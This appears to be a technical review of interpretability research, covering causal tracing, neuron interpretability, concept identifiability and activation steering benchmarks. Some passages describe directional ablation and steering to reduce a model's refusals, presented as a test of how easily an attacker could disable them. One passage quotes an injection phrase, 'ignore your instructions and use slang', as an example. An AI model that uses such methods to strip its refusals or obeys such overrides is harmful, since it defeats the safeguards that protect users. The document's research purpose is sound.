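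1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the engineer saves every activation. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the version of the example given by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*
2. In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens that make up "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
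3. In the restored run, she adds the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token position. The layers after it compute as normal. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed for the answer.

The tracing effect is the recovery in probability:

effect = P(Seattle | corrupted subject, restored activation) − P(Seattle | corrupted subject)

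Hase and colleagues divide the recovered probability by the total drop, here 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. An activation that raised the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462 would score (0.462 − 0.001) / 0.922, or one half. The engineer repeats the third run for each token position and layer. The prompt has nine tokens, so a model with 28 layers, such as GPT-J, requires 252 restored runs. The results form a map with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

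Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. As expected, activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also mattered, since the model's output is computed from them. The strong effect in the middle layers, before the model has processed "is in the city of", was a new finding.

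Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues then held this token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values and repeated the restoration. Clean activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it, so the early activations had affected the output through later MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

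The map is less precise than it looks because researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once. In Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, each restoration covers ten MLP layers, so a peak at layer 15 could come from any of the ten layers around it. Averages also hide differences between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many with their peak in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range the average suggests.

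A high tracing effect also doesn't show that the model needs that activation. If two places hold the same information, restoring either may be enough to recover the answer, and removing only one may do no harm. The engineer can test this by copying a corrupted activation into a clean run and checking whether the model still answers correctly. She can also replace the noise with a second prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, which keeps the activations closer to those of normal use. These tests don't show how the activation encodes the fact. Hase and colleagues also found that the tracing effect hardly predicts which layer is best to edit.

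### The dispute over neurons

Tracing can point to an MLP layer, but that layer has thousands of parts. The MLP's first matrix and non-linear function produce a list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix holds a fixed vector for every neuron. The MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. That would make neurons the obvious units to study, since they are already part of the model and need no extra training.

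For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret to explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic (2023) described the standard view that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Under this explanation, each neuron helps represent many concepts, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them.

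Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped establish this view, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its main evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. When researchers first studied Inception v1, its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

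In an essay on language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools and a different model. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons that extend what they detect in small steps. One detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

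*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is an easy comparison. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

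Support also came from outside Goodfire. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In November, Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the output using the J-lens, a readout that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. This can be consistent with the older view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs but contribute a single concept to the output. The John neuron, for example, activates for both a hacking tool and a Gospel, but its output is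 "John".

They may also be describing different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, SAEs would still have a use on the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

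The most specific objection concerns quantity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss may rise by 2.9 per cent, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
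|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. By that count, the model needs 12 per cent of its active neurons to stay within the limit, compared with the 7.8 per cent of expert neurons that Goodfire kept.

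Other researchers doubt that having readable neurons means understanding the model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. The new evidence makes a good case for trying neurons before training an SAE, but a list of 286,000 active neurons, each with a clear label, doesn't explain why the model chose its next word. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

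### When is a concept identifiable?

The data may not determine a single right set of concepts, although researchers who choose between neurons and SAE features usually assume there is one to find. Suppose two independent standard normal variables control a generated face, z₁ its age and z₂ its smile. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables, and each changes age and smile together. A generator that takes these as inputs and undoes the mixing before it draws the face produces exactly the same distribution of pictures, so no number of pictures can show which pair is the true one. The concepts are then not identifiable, which Méloux and colleagues consider critical to understanding why interpretability is prone to false discoveries.

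Kong and colleagues proved that concepts are identifiable under certain assumptions. They call true concepts Z and learned concepts Ẑ identified component-wise if every learned concept corresponds to exactly one true one:

Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(Z_π(i))

Here π only changes the order of the concepts, and hᵢ is an invertible function, so a learned "smile" may use another scale but can't contain any age. Their theory arranges concepts in levels, where a high-level concept such as "bicycle" depends on a fitting arrangement of lower-level parts such as wheels and handlebars. It makes four assumptions about the true concepts:

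- The picture and the concepts determine each other through a smooth, reversible function, once independent random details are included.
- The probability densities are smooth.
- Changes in a high-level concept affect its parts in sufficiently different ways. For a concept with n parts, n + 1 of its values must shift the parts' distribution in linearly independent directions.
- The graph of concepts is sparse. Every part must belong to some group of higher-level concepts that have only this part in common, as cars and bicycles might share only the wheel.

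The proof also assumes faithfulness, meaning that the graph reflects every statistical independence in the data. If a learned model reproduces the distribution of pictures exactly, satisfies the first two assumptions, and gives no concept more parts than it truly has, its concepts match the true ones at every level. The proof starts from the text prompts, whose variety identifies the most abstract concepts, and uses each level to identify the one below. Kong and colleagues use "knight" and "horse" to show how identification can fail. If the two always appear together in the data, a model learns them as one concept, and only pictures of one without the other can separate them.

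Kong and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell by training K-sparse SAEs at an early, a middle and a late denoising step, then using a causal discovery algorithm to connect the features into a graph. Removing the strongest feature changed pictures far more at the early step than at the late one, with a perceptual difference of 0.220 against 0.002. They take this as support for a hierarchy of concepts. But an early change would probably spread through the later steps in any case, so the result is weak evidence for these particular concepts.

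The method also only approximates the theorem's conditions, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem limits how many parts a concept has in the graph, whereas a K-sparse SAE limits how many features are active at once. In their tests, weak sparsity (a large K) gave a dense graph that was hard to interpret, and excessive sparsity (a small K) removed connections needed to explain the picture. Nobody knows the true concepts behind a photograph, so an engineer who chooses K because the graph looks sensible can't tell whether the theorem's conditions hold.

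## How does changing a model's activations change its output?

An engineer can make a model's replies more formal by adding a suitable direction to its activations. She can test whether a direction works by adding it and reading the replies, without knowing the one true set of concepts inside the model. Activation steering usually computes this direction by subtracting the model's activations on some examples from its activations on others.

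### From examples to a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out what has become the standard recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA):

1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used two-option questions with an answer letter added at the end. One question asks the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang. One text in the pair ends with the letter for consent and the other with the letter for refusal.
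2. Run every text through the model and save the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Average the activations of the positive texts (μ₊) and of the negative texts (μ₋), and subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. While the model generates a reply, replace h at that layer with h + αv, at every token after the user's prompt.

The subtraction cancels everything the two texts share, but any consistent difference between them stays in v, whether or not it was intended. In these experiments the activations always separated by answer letter, so if consent were always option A, v would partly represent the letter A.

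Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Plots of the activations suggest that very early layers work badly because they don't yet separate the positive and negative examples. For refusal, the examples in the smaller model formed separate clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor because the method needs no training.

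The current methods date from 2023, although researchers had optimised individual steering vectors before. In June, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads towards true answers. In August, Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". In October, *Representation Engineering* (2023) presented a general framework for reading and controlling concepts, and in December, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one.

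### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Two formal texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two informal ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so

v = (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0)

The second number varies within each set, but its average is the same in both, so it drops out. A new prompt then gives h = (2, 1). With α = 0.5, steering changes this to

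h′ = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 0) = (3.5, 1)

Let the two numbers be the model's scores for the formal word "Certainly" and the informal word "Sure". With only two words, softmax depends on the difference between the scores:

P(Certainly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference))

The difference rises from 1 to 2.5, which raises the chance of "Certainly" from 0.73 to 0.92. With α = −0.5, the activation becomes (0.5, 1) and the chance falls to 0.38.

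In a real model, the engineer adds the vector at a middle layer. The vector then changes the word scores directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, because later layers compute different results from the changed activations. The model also reads its own reply as it writes, so once "Certainly" is in the text, a formal second word is more likely even without further steering.

### What α does to the other words

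With two words, a larger α always makes the formal one more likely. With more words, increasing α can raise a word's probability and then lower it. Suppose "Sure", "Yes" and "Certainly" have scores of 2, 1 and −1, and each unit of α adds 0, 2 and 3 to them. The probability of "Yes" rises from 26 per cent at α = 0 to 58 per cent at α = 1, then falls to 27 per cent at α = 3 and 5 per cent at α = 5 as "Certainly" becomes more likely. A word gains probability only while the vector raises its score by more than the average increase across all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α because the words whose scores increase most become more likely.

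Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this pattern holds generally in a simplified model where each concept is a set of words. As α increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than words inside it, and only the words that the vector favours most keep becoming more likely. This leaves a useful range of α in which the target words are likely but the model still has several to choose from. The peaks depend on the prompt, so a fixed α can be too weak for one customer's prompt and too strong for another's. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found this rise and fall in experiments on a range of real language models.

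At very large α, the prompt stops affecting the output. A transformer rescales the final vector to a standard size before applying the last matrix, so if αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, the rescaled vector points along v whatever the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely next words with a "joy" vector added included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

### Removing a direction

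An engineer can also remove whatever lies along v, by projecting it out:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

In the example, h · v is 6 and ‖v‖² is 9, so she subtracts two thirds of v and gets (0, 1). The chance of "Certainly" falls to 0.27. The informal texts averaged 1 on the first coordinate, so setting it to 0 makes the activation less formal than the average informal text, not neutral. Zero means "no formality" only if the model uses it that way. For a neutral reply, she can set the coordinate to 2.5, halfway between the two averages.

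*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) credits this method, directional ablation, to Arditi and colleagues, and uses a difference of means scaled to length 1 as the direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the ablation at every layer and token position, which prevents the model from representing the direction anywhere in its residual stream. If the direction were removed only once, a later layer could write it back.

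If removing a direction from a model's activations makes a behaviour disappear, the model was using that direction. But *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that such experiments can't show how the model uses a concept.

Removing a concept can also damage neighbouring concepts. *PaCE* (2024) gives the example of removing "red" from an activation that means "red apple". Suppose red is the direction (1, 0) and apple is (0.6, 0.8), so the activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). The projection formula leaves (0, 0.8), which is no longer the apple direction, because the formula also removes the part of "apple" that lies along "red". PaCE instead writes the activation as a sum of known concepts and subtracts only the red term, leaving (0.6, 0.8). This requires a large dictionary of concept directions, and when those directions are linearly dependent, there is more than one way to write the sum.

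### Variants and the faults they address

A difference of means contains everything that separates the two sets of examples, wanted or not. One alternative is a feature direction dᵢ from a sparse autoencoder, which needs no contrasting texts. Besides adding a multiple of dᵢ, the engineer can fix the feature's strength at a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Researchers call this clamping. A researcher can pick the feature by its label, or pick the one whose activity best distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 steering methods and baselines, including both approaches.

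Learned methods use gradient descent to find an intervention based on its effect on the output, which subtraction and autoencoders don't take into account. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to increase the probability of replies that express it. RePS trains on preferences between replies. LoReFT learns a low-rank subspace, which is spanned by a small set of directions, and changes the activation only within it. This helps when one direction isn't enough. Yang and colleagues found that learned methods tended to balance the wanted effect against side effects better than methods without training.

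Another fault is the constant strength. CAA adds the same αv to every token of the reply, including "the" and the commas. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared this with what a prompt does. They had a model write replies under an instruction, for example to flatter the user, and ran the same replies through the model again without the instruction. Subtracting the two sets of activations gives the change that the instruction caused at each token. It was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore multiplies the vector by a gate:

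h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here z is the learned steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token, based on its activation. If w · h + b is negative, the gate is zero and the activation is unchanged. Heyman and Vandeputte trained these parameters either to reproduce the activations under the prompt or to make the prompted replies more likely. In both cases, they could drop the replies in which the prompt had failed.

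*Representation Engineering* addresses a related problem, the use of the same vector in every conversation, by computing a contrast vector for each input. The method runs the user's input under two opposite prompts, such as instructions to be truthful and untruthful, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This fits the vector to the input but requires more than three times as much computation while the model is in use.

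Addition also changes an activation's length, from 2.24 to 3.64 in the worked example. Since each layer rescales its input, a longer steering component shrinks the other components. *Angular Steering* (2025) and Spherical Steering, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, rotate the activation instead. Turning (2, 1) to the same angle as (3.5, 1) without changing its length gives about (2.15, 0.61), and the chance of "Certainly" is 0.82 instead of 0.92. Rotation limits how far steering can go, but it also shrinks the second coordinate from 1 to 0.61, even though v's second coordinate is 0.

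All these methods need a new computation for every concept. HyperSteer instead trains a separate network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a description such as "write formally" along with the model's current activations and outputs a steering vector. After training, the engineer can request a new concept in words, without collecting examples. She would still have to test whether the vector works for a concept unlike those in the training set.

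### Are concepts straight directions?

Most of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis. As *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes it, models represent many abstract concepts as approximately linear directions in the residual stream. In one formal version, an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions of length 1:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

A positive cⱼ means that concept j is present, and a negative cⱼ means that its opposite is present, if the concept has an opposite. An engineer could then measure formality by projecting h onto a direction, and change it by moving h along that direction. However, Hewitt's single vector for four different tasks suggests that being able to measure a concept along a direction doesn't guarantee that moving h along it will change that concept.

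The best evidence for the hypothesis is that such a crude method works at all. If formality had no consistent direction, averaging hundreds of differences would mostly cancel them out. Heyman and Vandeputte provide more specific evidence from flattery in a small Llama model, where PSR used one direction per layer and varied only the strength. From layer 10 onwards, PSR matched the original instruction's activations more closely than paraphrases of that instruction did.

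But the same method failed to reproduce some formatting instructions. The match to the prompted activations barely improved during training, which suggests that one direction per layer can't represent those instructions. Li and colleagues found a similar limit for truth. They trained a probe on an attention head to distinguish true from false answers, then trained a second probe at right angles to the first. The second was also more accurate than chance, so information about truth occupied more than one direction.

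The size of the effect also varies between concepts, and researchers explain this differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested CAA on six models and 38 datasets. They measured how well a behaviour responds to steering by the slope of the line that relates α to the gap between the scores of the wanted and unwanted answers. They then compared this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets of examples:

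SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of positives + variance of negatives)

In the worked example, the ratio is 9 / (2 + 1) = 3. Across the real datasets, it correlated at 0.76 with the response to steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai explain that v recovers the true direction better when the ratio is higher. In artificial data where they had chosen the true direction, the ratio closely tracked v's alignment with it. On this account, when the ratio is low, the concept may well be linear, but noisy examples hide its direction.

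Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that steering is more reliable when the two sets of activations are well separated. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours can't be approximated well by a straight direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data can't be used to test this because they built it on the assumption that concepts are linear. A better test is to change how the examples are written. If noise were the main problem, some ways of writing them should produce vectors that steer a behaviour when others fail. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that their vectors had different directions but were similarly successful overall and tended to work on the same behaviours. This supports Braun's explanation, although all seven types could share the same noise.

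Even if a model represents a concept along a line, its output may not respond linearly to steering. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) calculated how the effect of a steering vector curves when the vector changes slightly. Steering along the most sharply curved directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition they tested. Removing the component along these directions from a CAA vector typically shortened the vector by less than 3 per cent but cut the curvature along it to a quarter. A small part of a steering vector can therefore cause much of the instability. Another method, ODESteer, moves the activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one, so the path need not be straight.

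So the hypothesis is a useful approximation for many concepts but does not hold for all. An engineer can check how well her own examples separate before she relies on a vector.

### What steering offers that prompting does not

An engineer can adjust the strength of steering by changing a number, α. She can raise it from 0.4 to 0.5, whereas the step from "formal" to "quite formal" in a prompt has no fixed size. But α isn't in units of formality, so to get a reply with a formality score of 0.25, she has to score replies at several strengths and choose the closest. The best strength may differ from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues made α somewhat easier to interpret by measuring each shift in standard deviations of the activations along the steering direction.

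Changing activations can also shift a model's output against its instructions. Panickssery and colleagues added vectors to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat while giving it system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The average probability of the hallucinated answer was 0.54 with no instruction and 0.47 with an instruction to avoid hallucination. Adding the hallucination vector raised it to 0.68 despite that instruction. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect in this test, with or without a prompt.

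Turner and colleagues suspect that steering can also produce outputs that no prompt can. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Its training data contains no eloquent mathematics, so it correctly assigns such text a low probability, and perhaps no prompt can elicit it. Adding one vector for eloquence and another for mathematics might activate both abilities at once. This is plausible, but it is hard to show that no prompt would work, since Bhargava and colleagues' automated search often found short, meaningless prompts that made a model produce very unlikely words.

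Heyman and Vandeputte note that prompts are vulnerable to injection attacks, in which someone's text overrides the developer's instructions. A customer who writes "ignore your instructions and use slang" can't delete a steering vector, but the message still changes h. If it moves h far enough towards slang, the same αv may no longer be enough to prevent it.

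## How reliable is activation steering, and what does it damage?

An engineer who adds a formality vector and gets formal replies doesn't know whether the replies still answer the customer's question, or whether the model has become worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with something dangerous. She also doesn't know whether a sentence in the prompt would have had the same effect with fewer side effects. SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures wanted and unwanted effects together, and prompting does well on it.

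### Steering compared with prompting

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took up to 500 concepts from the feature labels of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of replies for training, with one reply in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. The baselines included fine-tuning and a prompt that another language model wrote for each concept.

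The suite has 15 measures. One covers the intended effect, concept expression, which a judge model scores as 0, 1 or 2 for each reply. Eleven cover side effects: relevance to the user's instruction, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, ability to follow exact instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones. The remaining three test whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

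Most methods have an adjustable strength, so a fair comparison needs a rule for setting it. Yang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest average of

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where C is concept expression, I is relevance to the instruction and F is fluency, each from 0 to 2. This is the harmonic mean that SteerEval also uses, and O is 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose a reply is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the question, so that it scores 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be a respectable 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0.

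O covers only two kinds of damage, so the main comparison uses all eleven side-effect measures. For each one, Yang and colleagues calculated how much worse the steered model did than the unsteered one, as a fraction of the measure's range, and averaged the eleven fractions. No steering method both expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt baseline and did less average damage. On the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR, the version of Prompt Steering Replacement that steers at every layer, raised concept expression by 1.30 points and worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range. On the smaller model, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points and worsened the measures by an average of 11%.

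A-PSR still expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt and had a higher O, so a benchmark based only on O would have ranked it first. Its lead disappears when the comparison includes more kinds of damage, but an engineer who needs a very strong effect may accept that damage.

Weighting all eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, that share fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore prefer a steering method to a prompt.

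Damage generally grew with steering strength, but some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vectors removed these gains or turned them into losses. At least part of the side effect therefore comes from a relationship between the concept and the skill being tested, because if steering only added noise, reversing the vector wouldn't matter.

The tests in other languages show a different kind of fragility. Yang and colleagues trained each method on English and then gave the model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are results for the smaller model, with English first in each pair and the average of the other four languages second:

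| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share of the gain in O kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 57% |
| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |

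The DiffMean vector added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency. An engineer who checked only whether the concept appeared would conclude that the vector transfers perfectly. However, DiffMean achieves much of its full effect with only a few training examples, while A-PSR needs many more.

### Earlier results and what small models leave open

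Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had already found prompting ahead early in 2025. They used the same two Gemma models and 500 concepts, and the harmonic mean was their main steering score. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, measured by the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. A detector that guesses would score 0.5. The results, averaged over two layers in each model, were:

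| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A direction that detects a concept well in a model's activations can still be poor at steering the output toward that concept. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst steering methods. Choosing SAE features by their detection score made them much better detectors but slightly worse steering directions.

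SAEs may deserve a better score than this. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts, so some features may have failed because their labels were wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and their SAE features came close to AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning baseline. LoRA scored 0.615 in the original results, so a score near that would be a large improvement for SAEs but would still leave them behind prompts.

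Both benchmarks tested small models from 2024. In AxBench, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the score for DiffMean stayed at 0.24. If larger models mainly get better at following instructions, prompting could have a greater advantage in current models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The task also favours prompts. Most of the targets are topics to mention, and the baseline prompt tells the model to mention them even where they don't fit. Safety researchers often want behaviour that a model may not produce on request, such as honest answers from a model that has learned to deceive. Neither benchmark tests this. The judge's scores are also rough. They correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other.

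### Why steering works for some behaviours and not others

Steering can work on average but still fail on many individual questions. Braun tested CAA on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Steering made the wanted answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 per cent for one behaviour to 50 per cent for another.

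Whether the example pairs agree on a direction is one predictor of success. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and each pair's own difference in activations, dᵢ:

agreement = average of (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The agreement is 1 when every pair points the same way. For example, if two pairs both give (3, 0), then v is (3, 0) and the agreement is 1. If they give (3, 4) and (3, −4) instead, the agreement drops to 0.6, and v is still (3, 0), although that isn't the right change for either example.

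Braun also measured how well the two groups of activations separate along v. With m for the mean position of each group along v and s² for its variance,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

The measure d′ is the distance between the groups in units of their typical spread. When agreement and d′ were higher, the effect tended to be larger and fewer questions moved the wrong way.

Bhattarai and Alhanai found the same pattern in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The correlation between directional agreement and the response to steering ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. For their signal-to-noise ratio, the range was 0.69 to 0.82, and the overall correlation of 0.76 fell only to 0.74 when they controlled for dataset or for layer. The ratio is a useful warning, but a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42 per cent of the variation unexplained. The number of dimensions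 in which the differences vary was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39. All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and they didn't test whether the models' text stays fluent for the behaviours that respond best to steering.

An engineer can't use the predictors to work out how to repair a bad vector. More examples of the same kind will rarely help. In Braun's tests, for most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500. Adding explicit instructions to the examples, one encouraging the behaviour and one discouraging it, greatly increased the agreement between pairs but didn't improve steering. The agreement probably rose because the same two instructions appear in every pair, which makes the differences similar whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently.

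Braun's classifier results aren't evidence for or against a good straight direction for unreliable behaviours. Trained classifiers found directions that separated the two groups with little overlap, even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, but Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

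### Leakage between safety behaviours

A steering vector that works can still have unintended effects on other behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested this across nine areas of safety with 18 datasets. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and then measured every other area. Reducing refusals tests how easily an attacker could disable them. They didn't try to increase refusals because earlier work had found that doing so with steering makes a model refuse everything.

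Their measure of leakage, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square change across all the datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Squaring makes every change count, including improvements, since an unplanned improvement is also a sign that the engineer isn't in full control.

Refusal was the easiest behaviour to steer. On Llama and Qwen, the two best methods, both based on removing a direction, achieved more than half of the possible change. Steering against bias never achieved more than a fifth of the possible change, perhaps because the models already did well on those tests. Side effects were worst for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations, where scores fell by up to 76 per cent. Reducing refusals lowered scores on everyday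 moral questions by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one model and 28 per cent to the left in another.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2 per cent, compared with more than 10 per cent for social behaviours and moral and political judgement in the Llama model. A developer who checked a steered model only on standard reasoning tests could easily conclude that steering had no side effects.

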